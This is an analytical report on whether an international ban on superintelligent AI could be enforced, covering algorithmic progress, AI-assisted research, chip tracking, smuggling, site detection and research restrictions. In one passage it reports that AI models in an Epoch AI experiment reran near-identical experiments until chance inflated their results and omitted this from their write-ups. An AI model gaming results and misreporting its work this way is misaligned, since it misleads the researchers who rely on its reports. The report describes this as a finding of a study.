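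The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some track how well a model predicts text, which depends mostly on its main training run. Others use scores on tests of ability, which also improve when developers use better data or refine a model after that run. Comparisons between individual models can also mislead. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model then seems to have needed little computation because the computation used for the large one isn't counted. A violator could use this shortcut for as long as good models were available to copy from, but it would probably not produce a model much better than those.

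Uncertainty about r, the rate at which methods improve, changes the formula's answer much more than uncertainty about the starting cost C₀. A tenfold error in C₀ changes the answer by 2.1 years if methods improve 3× a year, and by about seven months at 60×. A planner who knew how fast methods would improve could therefore be badly wrong about the cost of superintelligence and still estimate fairly well how long a limit would last after someone first reached it.

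The owner of the 16 chips could match a 10²⁶ model of today in far less than 400 years by waiting for better methods before starting to train. If methods improve threefold a year, the quickest plan is to wait about five and a half years and then train for 11 months, for a total of about six and a half years. If they improve 60-fold a year, the whole plan takes two years. Memory would be an obstacle, because 16 H100s hold only about 1.3 terabytes in total and training takes several times as much memory as storing the weights. The owner would need a smaller model with the same abilities, which better methods have often made possible.

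### Why the past may be a poor guide

These calculations assume that r stays constant, but much of the past improvement came from a few discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 computing levels) to replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer, which can process a whole passage at once. Most of the rest came from a better division of computation between the size of a model and the amount of data it reads. Progress therefore consisted of long stretches of modest improvement and a couple of jumps, and the next jump could come next month or in ten years.

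The same paper finds that the gains depend on scale, with large runs benefiting much more than small ones. This offers a ban little protection against small groups, because the paper's small runs use 10¹⁶ operations, which the 16 chips would perform in just over a second. A violator who spends months on a run is working at a scale where the discoveries have helped.

A ban would itself lower the rate. Researchers improve methods by testing ideas on chips, and they have had more chips every year. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computing raised to the power 0.45. In this model, if a ban cut research computing to a hundredth of its present level and left labour unchanged, progress would slow to about an eighth of its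 former speed, and a thousandfold fall that would have taken three years would take 24. Nobody has tested the model under a cut of that size, but an estimate of r from years when research computing was growing may be too high under a working ban. Restrictions on the research itself would lower the rate further.

Supporters of a ban worry more about the opposite error. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that a single paper in 2017 made it practical to train useful language models on specialised commercial chips. If another discovery made powerful AI trainable on ordinary consumer hardware, controls would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. Governments could not take back such a discovery the way they can recover smuggled chips. Barnett calls an entirely new and far more efficient approach speculative, but classes it, like continued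 progress in methods, as almost impossible to reverse.

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work for longer on each problem, and a limit on training does not cover that computation. Barnett thinks this loophole may be manageable if dangerous results require so much computation that only large, monitored clusters can supply it. If training across great distances became efficient enough, volunteers who pooled many small computers could also weaken a rule that applies to each cluster separately.

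### AI that does AI research

So far, the scarcity of expert researchers has limited the number of capable groups. AI could remove that limit by doing the research itself, and Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective. If AI could carry out research alone, people without expertise would become potential violators. Even if it only helped experts work faster, it would raise r and so bring costs down sooner, though it would not immediately add to the number of potential violators.

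The best recent test of whether AI can work alone gave a discouraging result for anyone hoping to replace a research team. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a new way of improving a model after its main training. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

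On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5 produced no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance made their methods look better, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the original paper. Astra got the best score in the experiment by partly reconstructing the published technique, but it also fell short of the original.

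The experiment is especially relevant to a ban because 16 chips can supply its budget of 3,000 GPU-hours in about eight days. An isolated builder with such a cluster and a good model would be in roughly the position Epoch AI set up, except that he could continue for years. He would also have to catch the false results himself, and would have little computing power to waste on them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and warns that most tests of AI's research ability use narrow tasks in which success is easy to verify. Still, Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast", so an enforcer could not rely on this result for long.

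The evidence on whether AI speeds up experts is more mixed. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI was automating some of the work, but humans remained involved. On 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

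The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and that he did not claim the process runs without people. AI can help greatly with coding while the whole project still has to wait for experiments to finish. The company had also released three more Gemini 4 models since Argon, so its view may have changed with experience. A company also has more reason to be cautious about such claims in a safety assessment than in an interview about a run of successful products. The October finding is more useful for a ban because it concerns the speed of the whole process.

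Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the company's data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed some 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

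Two commentators draw very different conclusions from METR's figures. One is Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast, since they still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. She thinks the necessary speed-up is perhaps tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees informally report. If better AI keeps speeding up the work on its successors, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She adds that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, which counteracts this acceleration.

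Tadepalli suspects that METR overstated AI's share of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and after allowing for this, he puts AI's own share below half. If experiments depend heavily on chips, a ban could slow progress by limiting the chips available for research, even when AI supplies unlimited labour. If AI labour matters more, a small group with a capable model could improve its methods without many experiments, and a limit on training runs would do less to stop it.

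If methods improve twice as fast, r in the earlier formula is squared, so a threefold yearly fall becomes ninefold and a thousandfold fall takes 3.1 years instead of 6.3. This conversion is only rough, because METR measured ability rather than cost. The company that found the new methods would benefit first, and outsiders would gain only when it published them, employees left or someone stole them. But outsiders can use public models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that those models' AI research skills are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

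### Ten builders or a thousand

In the earlier example of 100 groups, each group made only one attempt, but people could go on trying for as long as a ban lasted. Suppose that n groups could build a superintelligence, and that each has a chance p of doing so undetected in any one year. One group fails to do so in one year with probability 1 − p. If every group and every year is independent of the others, the chance that nobody succeeds in T years is

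(1 − p)ⁿᵀ.

If p = 0.001, each group has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the ban each year. Over a 20-year ban, the chance of no violation is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent, with ten groups, and 0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, with 1,000 groups. To restore the 82 percent with 1,000 groups, the enforcer would have to make each group a hundred times less likely to succeed. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured p.

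A thousand groups is a plausible number if costs fall far enough. *Why a research ban?* guesses that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter 99.9 percent of people, and expects the police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest. If the same share applied to building forbidden AI, and a million people owned suitable hardware, 1,000 of them would not be deterred.

The assumption of independence is false, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. A leaked method would improve every group's chances in the same year, while a new way of finding hidden clusters would reduce them all. The same unknown facts about the technology also affect every group. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody outside the largest companies can build a superintelligence, and an even chance that p is 0.002. The average p is still 0.001, but the chance that 1,000 groups all fail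 for 20 years rises from almost zero to about 50 percent. If they do all fail, the ban survives because the task was too hard for them, and the enforcer might never know how little its work contributed.

n will not stay the same for 20 years either. If falling costs raise the number of capable groups from ten in the first decade to 1,000 in the second, the chance of no violation is about 90 percent for the first decade but about 0.004 percent for the full 20 years, so almost all of the danger comes in the second decade. An enforcer that cannot make p much smaller has to keep n from growing, either by controlling who has the chips or by slowing the discoveries that reduce how many chips are needed.

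## Controlling AI chips and finding hidden sites

To keep the number of capable groups small, an enforcer has to know who has the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be supervised. An authority would then have to steer new chips to supervised sites, make sure nobody at those sites breaks the rules, and find the chips that are already elsewhere. Leaving aside law, commerce and national sovereignty, they think it is already technically possible to control new chips and supervise known ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of these to fail, as forbidden training comes to need less hardware.

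### The supply of new chips

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies data to the processor quickly, and TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins memory and processor into one unit. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could, in 2023, make chips with circuits about as fine as AI chips need. Inspectors at those factories could monitor nearly all production.

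The MIRI draft agreement would require tracking each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and even a broken chip would stay on record until an inspector certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues would let member countries trade chips fairly freely but would restrict sales of chip-making machines even among members, because a country that bought the machines and then left the agreement could go on producing chips for years. They note that inspectors can easily tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and specialised circuits.

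If tracking failed, governments could halt chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort when they call the supply problem solvable. It would certainly work, because nobody can build a secret factory for such chips today, but it becomes more expensive every month. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If 1 percent of that output went missing, it would equal 20,000 H100s. China is also building its own supply chain, so a coalition without China could not rely on ASML and TSMC indefinitely.

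Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold. That seems right, because new chips come from factories with known addresses, while a chip sold three years ago may have changed hands several times.

### Lessons from export controls

American controls on chip exports to China are the closest real-world test of whether a government can keep AI chips from particular buyers. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

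Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways. First, it added up the shipments alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a guess influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Second, it multiplied the probable number of dealers in China by the probable sales of each. The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. Their closeness is only mildly reassuring because both methods draw on some of the same journalism.

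Trade records show that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, but customs figures often disagree for other reasons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for AI chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the sellers' figures were patchy and probably unreliable.

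The United States has begun to prosecute the larger schemes. On 19 March 2026, it arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Within a week, an FBI investigation led to three more arrests over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, according to *AI Chip Smuggling* by the British research group BISI. On 8 December, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the Super Micro case and linked the scheme to Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The accused allegedly deceived US inspectors after the chips had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The Super Micro co-founder is awaiting trial, and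 prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia of taking part.

Megaspeed and Super Micro together account for about nine-tenths of the smuggling that Epoch AI could document. Epoch AI treated them as separate cases, so its documented total is too high if the same servers were involved in both. This concentration makes enforcement more promising, because a few large diversions are easier to investigate than thousands of small shipments in suitcases. Epoch AI cites reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A compulsory register with regular inspections might have exposed a gap of that size within months.

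The export controls never included such a register, which is one reason to expect a ban to work better. Another is that selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers only have to hide them from other countries. Under the MIRI draft, China would search for them too. But the chips would still pass through the same chain of distributors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate this month that his company struggles to control diversion because it probably starts with its "customer's customer's customer", Oreskovic reports.

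Prosecution is also slow compared with training. The alleged Super Micro scheme began in 2024 and led to arrests in 2026, whereas 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI limit in 2.3 days. Even a leak of a small percentage can be dangerous. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, yet it could fill 66 sites of 10,000 H100s each. Scher and colleagues argue that for old chips in general, the number left unsupervised matters, however small their share of the total.

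### Supervising the chips that are known

The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to memory as well as speed, and chips count together if they are in the same place or work together over a network. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility. Each government would have 120 days to register these clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips and their serial numbers where available, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days.

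Registered chips would still belong to their owners. A company with more than 10,000 H100s could normally keep them where they are and admit inspectors. An owner with fewer than 1,000 would have to send them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could make this more attractive by buying the chips or offering cheap electricity. Some private businesses already have permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without inspectors on site.

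One way to stop a supervised data centre from training new models is to slow the connections between its chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing inference. Inspectors could also measure electricity use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software using such signals has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to mislead it.

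A more thorough method is to check the operator's account of the work. During training, the operator would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record which data it used between them. An inspector could then choose one interval, repeat the training from the earlier copy and see whether the result matched the later one. Repeating a few random intervals would take much less computing than repeating the whole run. Ansari says this method still needs research because nobody has developed a version that is both provably secure and efficient.

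*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes some less technical checks. Inspectors could compare a new data centre with its declared design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants. They could also check whether a company's claims are plausible. For example, a large AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulation would deserve a closer look.

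If no check gives enough assurance, the MIRI draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about supervised sites largely because of this option, since an operator can cut the power to a whole building at one point. Switching off a data centre prevents training, but it also stops the centre from serving customers, so the promise that people could keep using today's AI depends on monitoring methods that are partly unproven. Governments may also refuse to admit foreign inspectors to military sites, a problem that a ban only on private builders would avoid.

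Many private builders would rent chips rather than own them. Cloud companies already record who rents which chips and for how long, for billing. Ansari considers it feasible to make these companies check customers' identities as banks do. The Biden administration ordered them to do this for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Each company has records of only its own customers, so an authority would need to combine them. A volunteer group that spent $1 million on rented chips would probably be much easier to notice this way than by satellite.

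### Controls built into the chip

Engineers have proposed adding devices to the chips so that inspectors don't have to stay on site. Ansari examines 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and finds that the ones most useful for verifying a treaty are the least developed.

Location checking is among the chip controls closest to being ready. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow the area. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. H100 chips already contain secure hardware that could support the check.

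Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less confident, because they think current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent false answers. Scher and colleagues expect location checks to work best against individuals and smugglers but poorly against a determined state, which would make them more useful for a ban on private development than for a treaty between rivals. They also note that existing chips would need new software, which owners could refuse to install.

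Meters that count a chip's operations are further off. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults, so they do little to stop an owner from altering them. A purpose-built meter could work with a licence for a set amount of computation. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or, in one proposal, slow to 1 percent of its normal speed. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If the work began in 2027, enough of them would not be in use before the middle of 2032.

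Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that development would take two to five years, and they had seen no significant progress by late 2025. They think existing chips could be adapted in one or two years once engineers had a secure design, provided the authorities already knew where the chips were. Until then, a ban would depend mainly on inspectors.

The most contentious device is a remote off-switch. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for one in every AI chip, comparing it to a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown. They admit that it would not be enough on its own, since a dangerous system might give no warning, and people might react badly if it did. Ansari thinks the main objection is political. Whoever could switch off another country's chips would have enormous power over its economy, and plans that require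 several governments to agree exist only in outline. An off-switch would also attract hackers.

### How large a site must be to be seen

Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing plans focus more on supervising known chips than on finding unknown ones. But if some large clusters go unregistered, even perfect supervision of the rest will not enforce the ban.

An enforcer can look for hidden chips by searching records or physical sites. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving perhaps a million untraced, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

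The limit is very rough. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an accounting error that had inflated its total by about a million H100-equivalents, because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from those of "other" owners. The error was as large as the whole stock that might be hidden. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for very large sites.

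The main clue on the ground is heat, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat and the cooling equipment usually sits outside the building. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need for forbidden training if its chips ran at half their rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
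|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for the building's size | 2.3 days | 7.7 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those of a hotel or hospital | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 7.7 months | 64 years |

A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it has cooling towers more typical of a much larger building. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has no cooling towers, and its remaining equipment could belong to a supermarket.

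Joshua Clymer tested how well software could recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that his classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below that level, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they base their figure of 10,000 H100s on this analysis alone. They say it shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers with public images. However, the figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

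Data centres are also easier to recognise in a picture than to find. Epoch AI warns that some are too obscure for its researchers to discover and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Satellites probably cannot show whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers, according to Scher and Thiergart, so an inspector would have to go inside to check.

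The MIRI schedule seems more ambitious than this evidence allows. Governments would supervise every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and above 16 within two years. Scher and colleagues don't expect satellites to find the smaller clusters, so they rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with builders and technicians, and tip-offs. They are unsure about finding clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Because most AI chips are in a few very large sites, the early deadlines would still cover most of the world's AI computing power.

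A government can search for private builders on its own territory more easily than for a project hidden by a foreign state, which is Koopmanschap and Barten's hardest case. At home, it can demand electricity bills, customs forms and tax returns, and it can question suppliers. A company that bought 1,000 chips from an ordinary distributor and ran them would have an invoice and a large electricity bill. Smuggled chips are harder to trace because, as Barnett notes, they may have no formal records. Small sites with smuggled chips are the most likely to escape both kinds of search.

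### One illegal site among 30,000

Even a good test produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Suppose that there are 30,000 and that one of them is illegal. Suppose too that a test based on images and electricity records catches 90 percent of illegal sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of legal ones. The expected number of false alarms is

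29,999 × 0.01 ≈ 300.

The chance that any particular flagged site is the illegal one is

0.9 / (0.9 + 300) ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 330. An official who raided a flagged site on this evidence would almost always find a lawful business, and a judge might well refuse a warrant. There is also a 10 percent chance that the illegal site is not on the list at all.

Three hundred inspections would be possible. Under START I, a nuclear arms treaty, inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years. A government could also apply a second test before sending inspectors. If that test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, only about three false alarms would remain, and a site flagged by both tests would have roughly a one in five chance of being illegal. But the two tests together would catch the illegal site only 81 percent of the time.

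A search for hidden data centres would produce far more false alarms, because it must look beyond the known ones. In the United States alone, millions of businesses use about as much electricity as 100 H100s. The same test applied to two million of them would produce 20,000 false alarms. To bring that back to 300, the test would have to wrongly flag only 0.015 percent of legal sites. These error rates are invented, and Ansari knows of no published study that measures how often electricity monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. A tip-off from an employee could help more than a slightly better sensor, since it might narrow two million candidates to one address.

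### Gaming cards and ordinary computers

Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis and leave others to determine whether people could use them to break a ban. The omission matters because shops have sold millions of these cards without recording who has them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, has 24 gigabytes of memory and performs about 165 trillion operations a second, a sixth of the speed of an H100.

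The MIRI draft does cover gaming cards in principle. Its definition of AI chips may include hardware designed for other purposes that can be adapted to AI. Measured by speed, about 96 RTX 4090s would reach the draft's 16-chip limit, but 54 would exceed its memory limit. A gaming centre with 60 machines on one network, each with one of these cards, could therefore be a covered cluster, and its owner might have to register it or move the cards to a supervised data centre. Governments would presumably grant an exemption, but they would then have to check that exempt centres were really used for games.

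This is a small example of the objection that controlling AI computation will eventually require controlling all computation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that most people do not keep dozens of top-of-the-line AI chips in their garages and would hardly notice a ban. That is true of the rules they propose for now, since a household with one gaming computer is far below every limit in the MIRI draft and its owner would have nothing to register.

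How long a limit on AI chips can spare home computers depends on how quickly the computing power needed for training falls. If it falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in about four years a single RTX 4090 gaming card could do the training that now takes 16 H100s. To keep the same protection, the authorities would have to lower the limit until it covered home computers. Barnett suggests that if people could train a catastrophically dangerous model by linking many small computers, governments might ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. That would affect people who had never trained a model.

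Scher and colleagues largely concede the point. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They propose restricting research that reduces the compute needed for training, so that the limit doesn't have to fall.

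## Restricting research and released models

Chip controls alone would not work for long, because better methods keep reducing the number of chips a private developer needs, and a developer who uses a published model can skip training altogether. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Much of that research would escape the chip rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of the new methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations in total. The MIRI draft agreement lets people keep twice as many chips unsupervised and requires no approval for training below 10²² operations. At $2 an hour per H100, renting the computing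 for 10²¹ operations costs about $1,100.

### The case for a research ban

A long ban that limited only computation would fail if methods kept improving steadily. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold in two years, and a government could allow for that by setting its initial limit nine times lower. Over 20 years it falls about 3.5 billion-fold (3²⁰), which is too much for any initial margin to cover. The case for restricting research is therefore much weaker if the goal is only a short pause.

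Another jump like the transformer could make a limit on computation ineffective with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. They also point out that people learn from much less data than AI models do, which they take as evidence that far better methods exist. The comparison shows that more efficient learning is possible, but not how close anyone is to finding it.

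The draft would restrict four lines of work: better methods of training general-purpose AI, methods of training across scattered sites, better ways of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Officials would class each project as either controlled, which researchers could continue under supervision, or prohibited. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, or let anyone under their jurisdiction carry it out. Research on particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, would stay legal.

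Such a ban would slow research without ending it. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. In the simple model that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, with research computing unchanged, that cut would mean the computation needed falls between 1.1-fold and 1.4-fold a year instead of threefold. Over 20 years, it would fall by a factor of between 6 and 500 instead of 3.5 billion. An enforcer could plan for a factor of six by starting with a low limit. The calculation assumes that people do the research, and AI that could do it alone would undo most of the benefit.

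### Objections to banning research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and hope that the damage outside AI would be negligible. That seems optimistic. Better ways to train general models often make medical and scientific models cheaper too, and a ban on more efficient chips would leave permitted services running on chips that waste electricity. The restrictions could also hinder safety research, because some of it improves the models it studies. For example, researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots far more useful.

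The boundary of the offence is also unclear. The draft covers methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing needed, which plainly includes the imaginary researcher's method that cut it to a tenth. But 24 improvements of 10 percent each, none of them dramatic, have about the same combined effect. A statistician who finds a better way to fit weather models may also have unknowingly found a way to train language models with less computing.

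Scher suggests that researchers in sensitive fields register their plans in advance. An authority could then warn honest researchers before they broke the rules, and violators could not claim to have broken them by accident. He concedes that it is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to. An American criminal court would probably want a more exact list of forbidden methods, and it might also treat publication as protected speech.

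Researchers could also move, and Barnett warns that tracking them would fail if they settled in countries that refused to cooperate. The MIRI draft tries to stop companies from evading the ban by splitting work among member countries. If a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments must stop it. If the United States imposed a ban alone, other governments would have no such obligation, and a developer in Texas could still use a paper published in Shenzhen.

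Governments could pay researchers to stay in permitted work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists. If supporting each researcher cost $500,000 a year, supporting 5,000 would cost $2.5 billion a year, somewhat less than the chips for one frontier training run.

*Why a research ban?* concedes that a ban could not stop scientists from thinking about better methods in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. The essential part of a method may be short enough to memorise. But an untested idea has limited value. Scher cites AI developers who report that many methods succeed in small experiments and then fail at a larger scale. A serious project would therefore eventually need a bigger cluster, which is easier to find. A research ban would probably work best against this later testing, and against the open publishing, funding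 and hiring that let thousands of people build on one another's results.

### How many people could do the research

Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and argue that this is few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. The table lists some of the groups they counted. The last column assumes that inspectors interview each person twice a year and that one inspector can conduct 200 interviews a year.

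| Group | Approximate size | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People whom one laboratory head would trust to develop a frontier model | under 150 | 2 |
| Technical staff of the leading AI companies | 5,000 | 50 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 |
| Users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 8 million | 80,000 |

The figure of 5,000 is the 2,708 people credited on six leading models plus an allowance for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that publish no usable list. It is rough because long credits include people who did little research and the lists date from 2024 and 2025. Even if the true number were three times as high, 150 interviewers could see everyone twice a year.

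A more serious problem is that the count covers people who build frontier models now, whereas a research ban must cover anyone who might find a better method. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers with ordinary hardware, and those people may never have worked for an AI company. Tens of thousands is a plausible estimate of the number of people who can do mainstream research on large models, where experience is scarce and gaining it requires expensive clusters. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people could do unconventional research, or of what amateurs could do with capable AI assistants.

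MIRI's publications also give different estimates of how many people would persist. *Why a research ban?* predicts that 0.1 percent would be undeterred, which would be 70 of the 70,000 conference-goers. If the number of people is proportional to the amount of effort, Scher's range of 1 to 10 percent would leave 700 to 7,000. Police could watch 70 people closely, but 7,000 is more than the estimated technical staff of the leading companies today.

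### Checking compliance

Scher lists 28 measures for checking compliance with a research ban or reinforcing it. Companies with the skills and chips to break the ban, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would have to declare themselves and accept supervision. AI could screen their code and experiment records and alert a human inspector only when it found a suspicious new training method, so most trade secrets would stay private. The AI might miss a well-disguised method, and inspectors would have to confirm that the company had submitted all its code. Auditors could also work on site, and employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that they knew of no forbidden research. Scher considers such statements cheap but ineffective against a skilled violator.

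Inspectors could use interviews to reach people outside those companies. They could ask former frontier researchers what they now do, who pays them and which computers they use, and then compare the answers with other records. They would have reason to look further if the answers and records didn't match, or if several specialists disappeared from their usual jobs. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed.

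But someone with a secret project at home could easily give a consistent account. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. If one wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest people, each round of interviews with 5,000 researchers would cast suspicion on about 250 of them.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective at finding secret projects. An insider can supply an address, names and documents, and investigators can then seek a warrant to search for the notes and code that researchers usually keep. The MIRI draft would void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to informants and their families.

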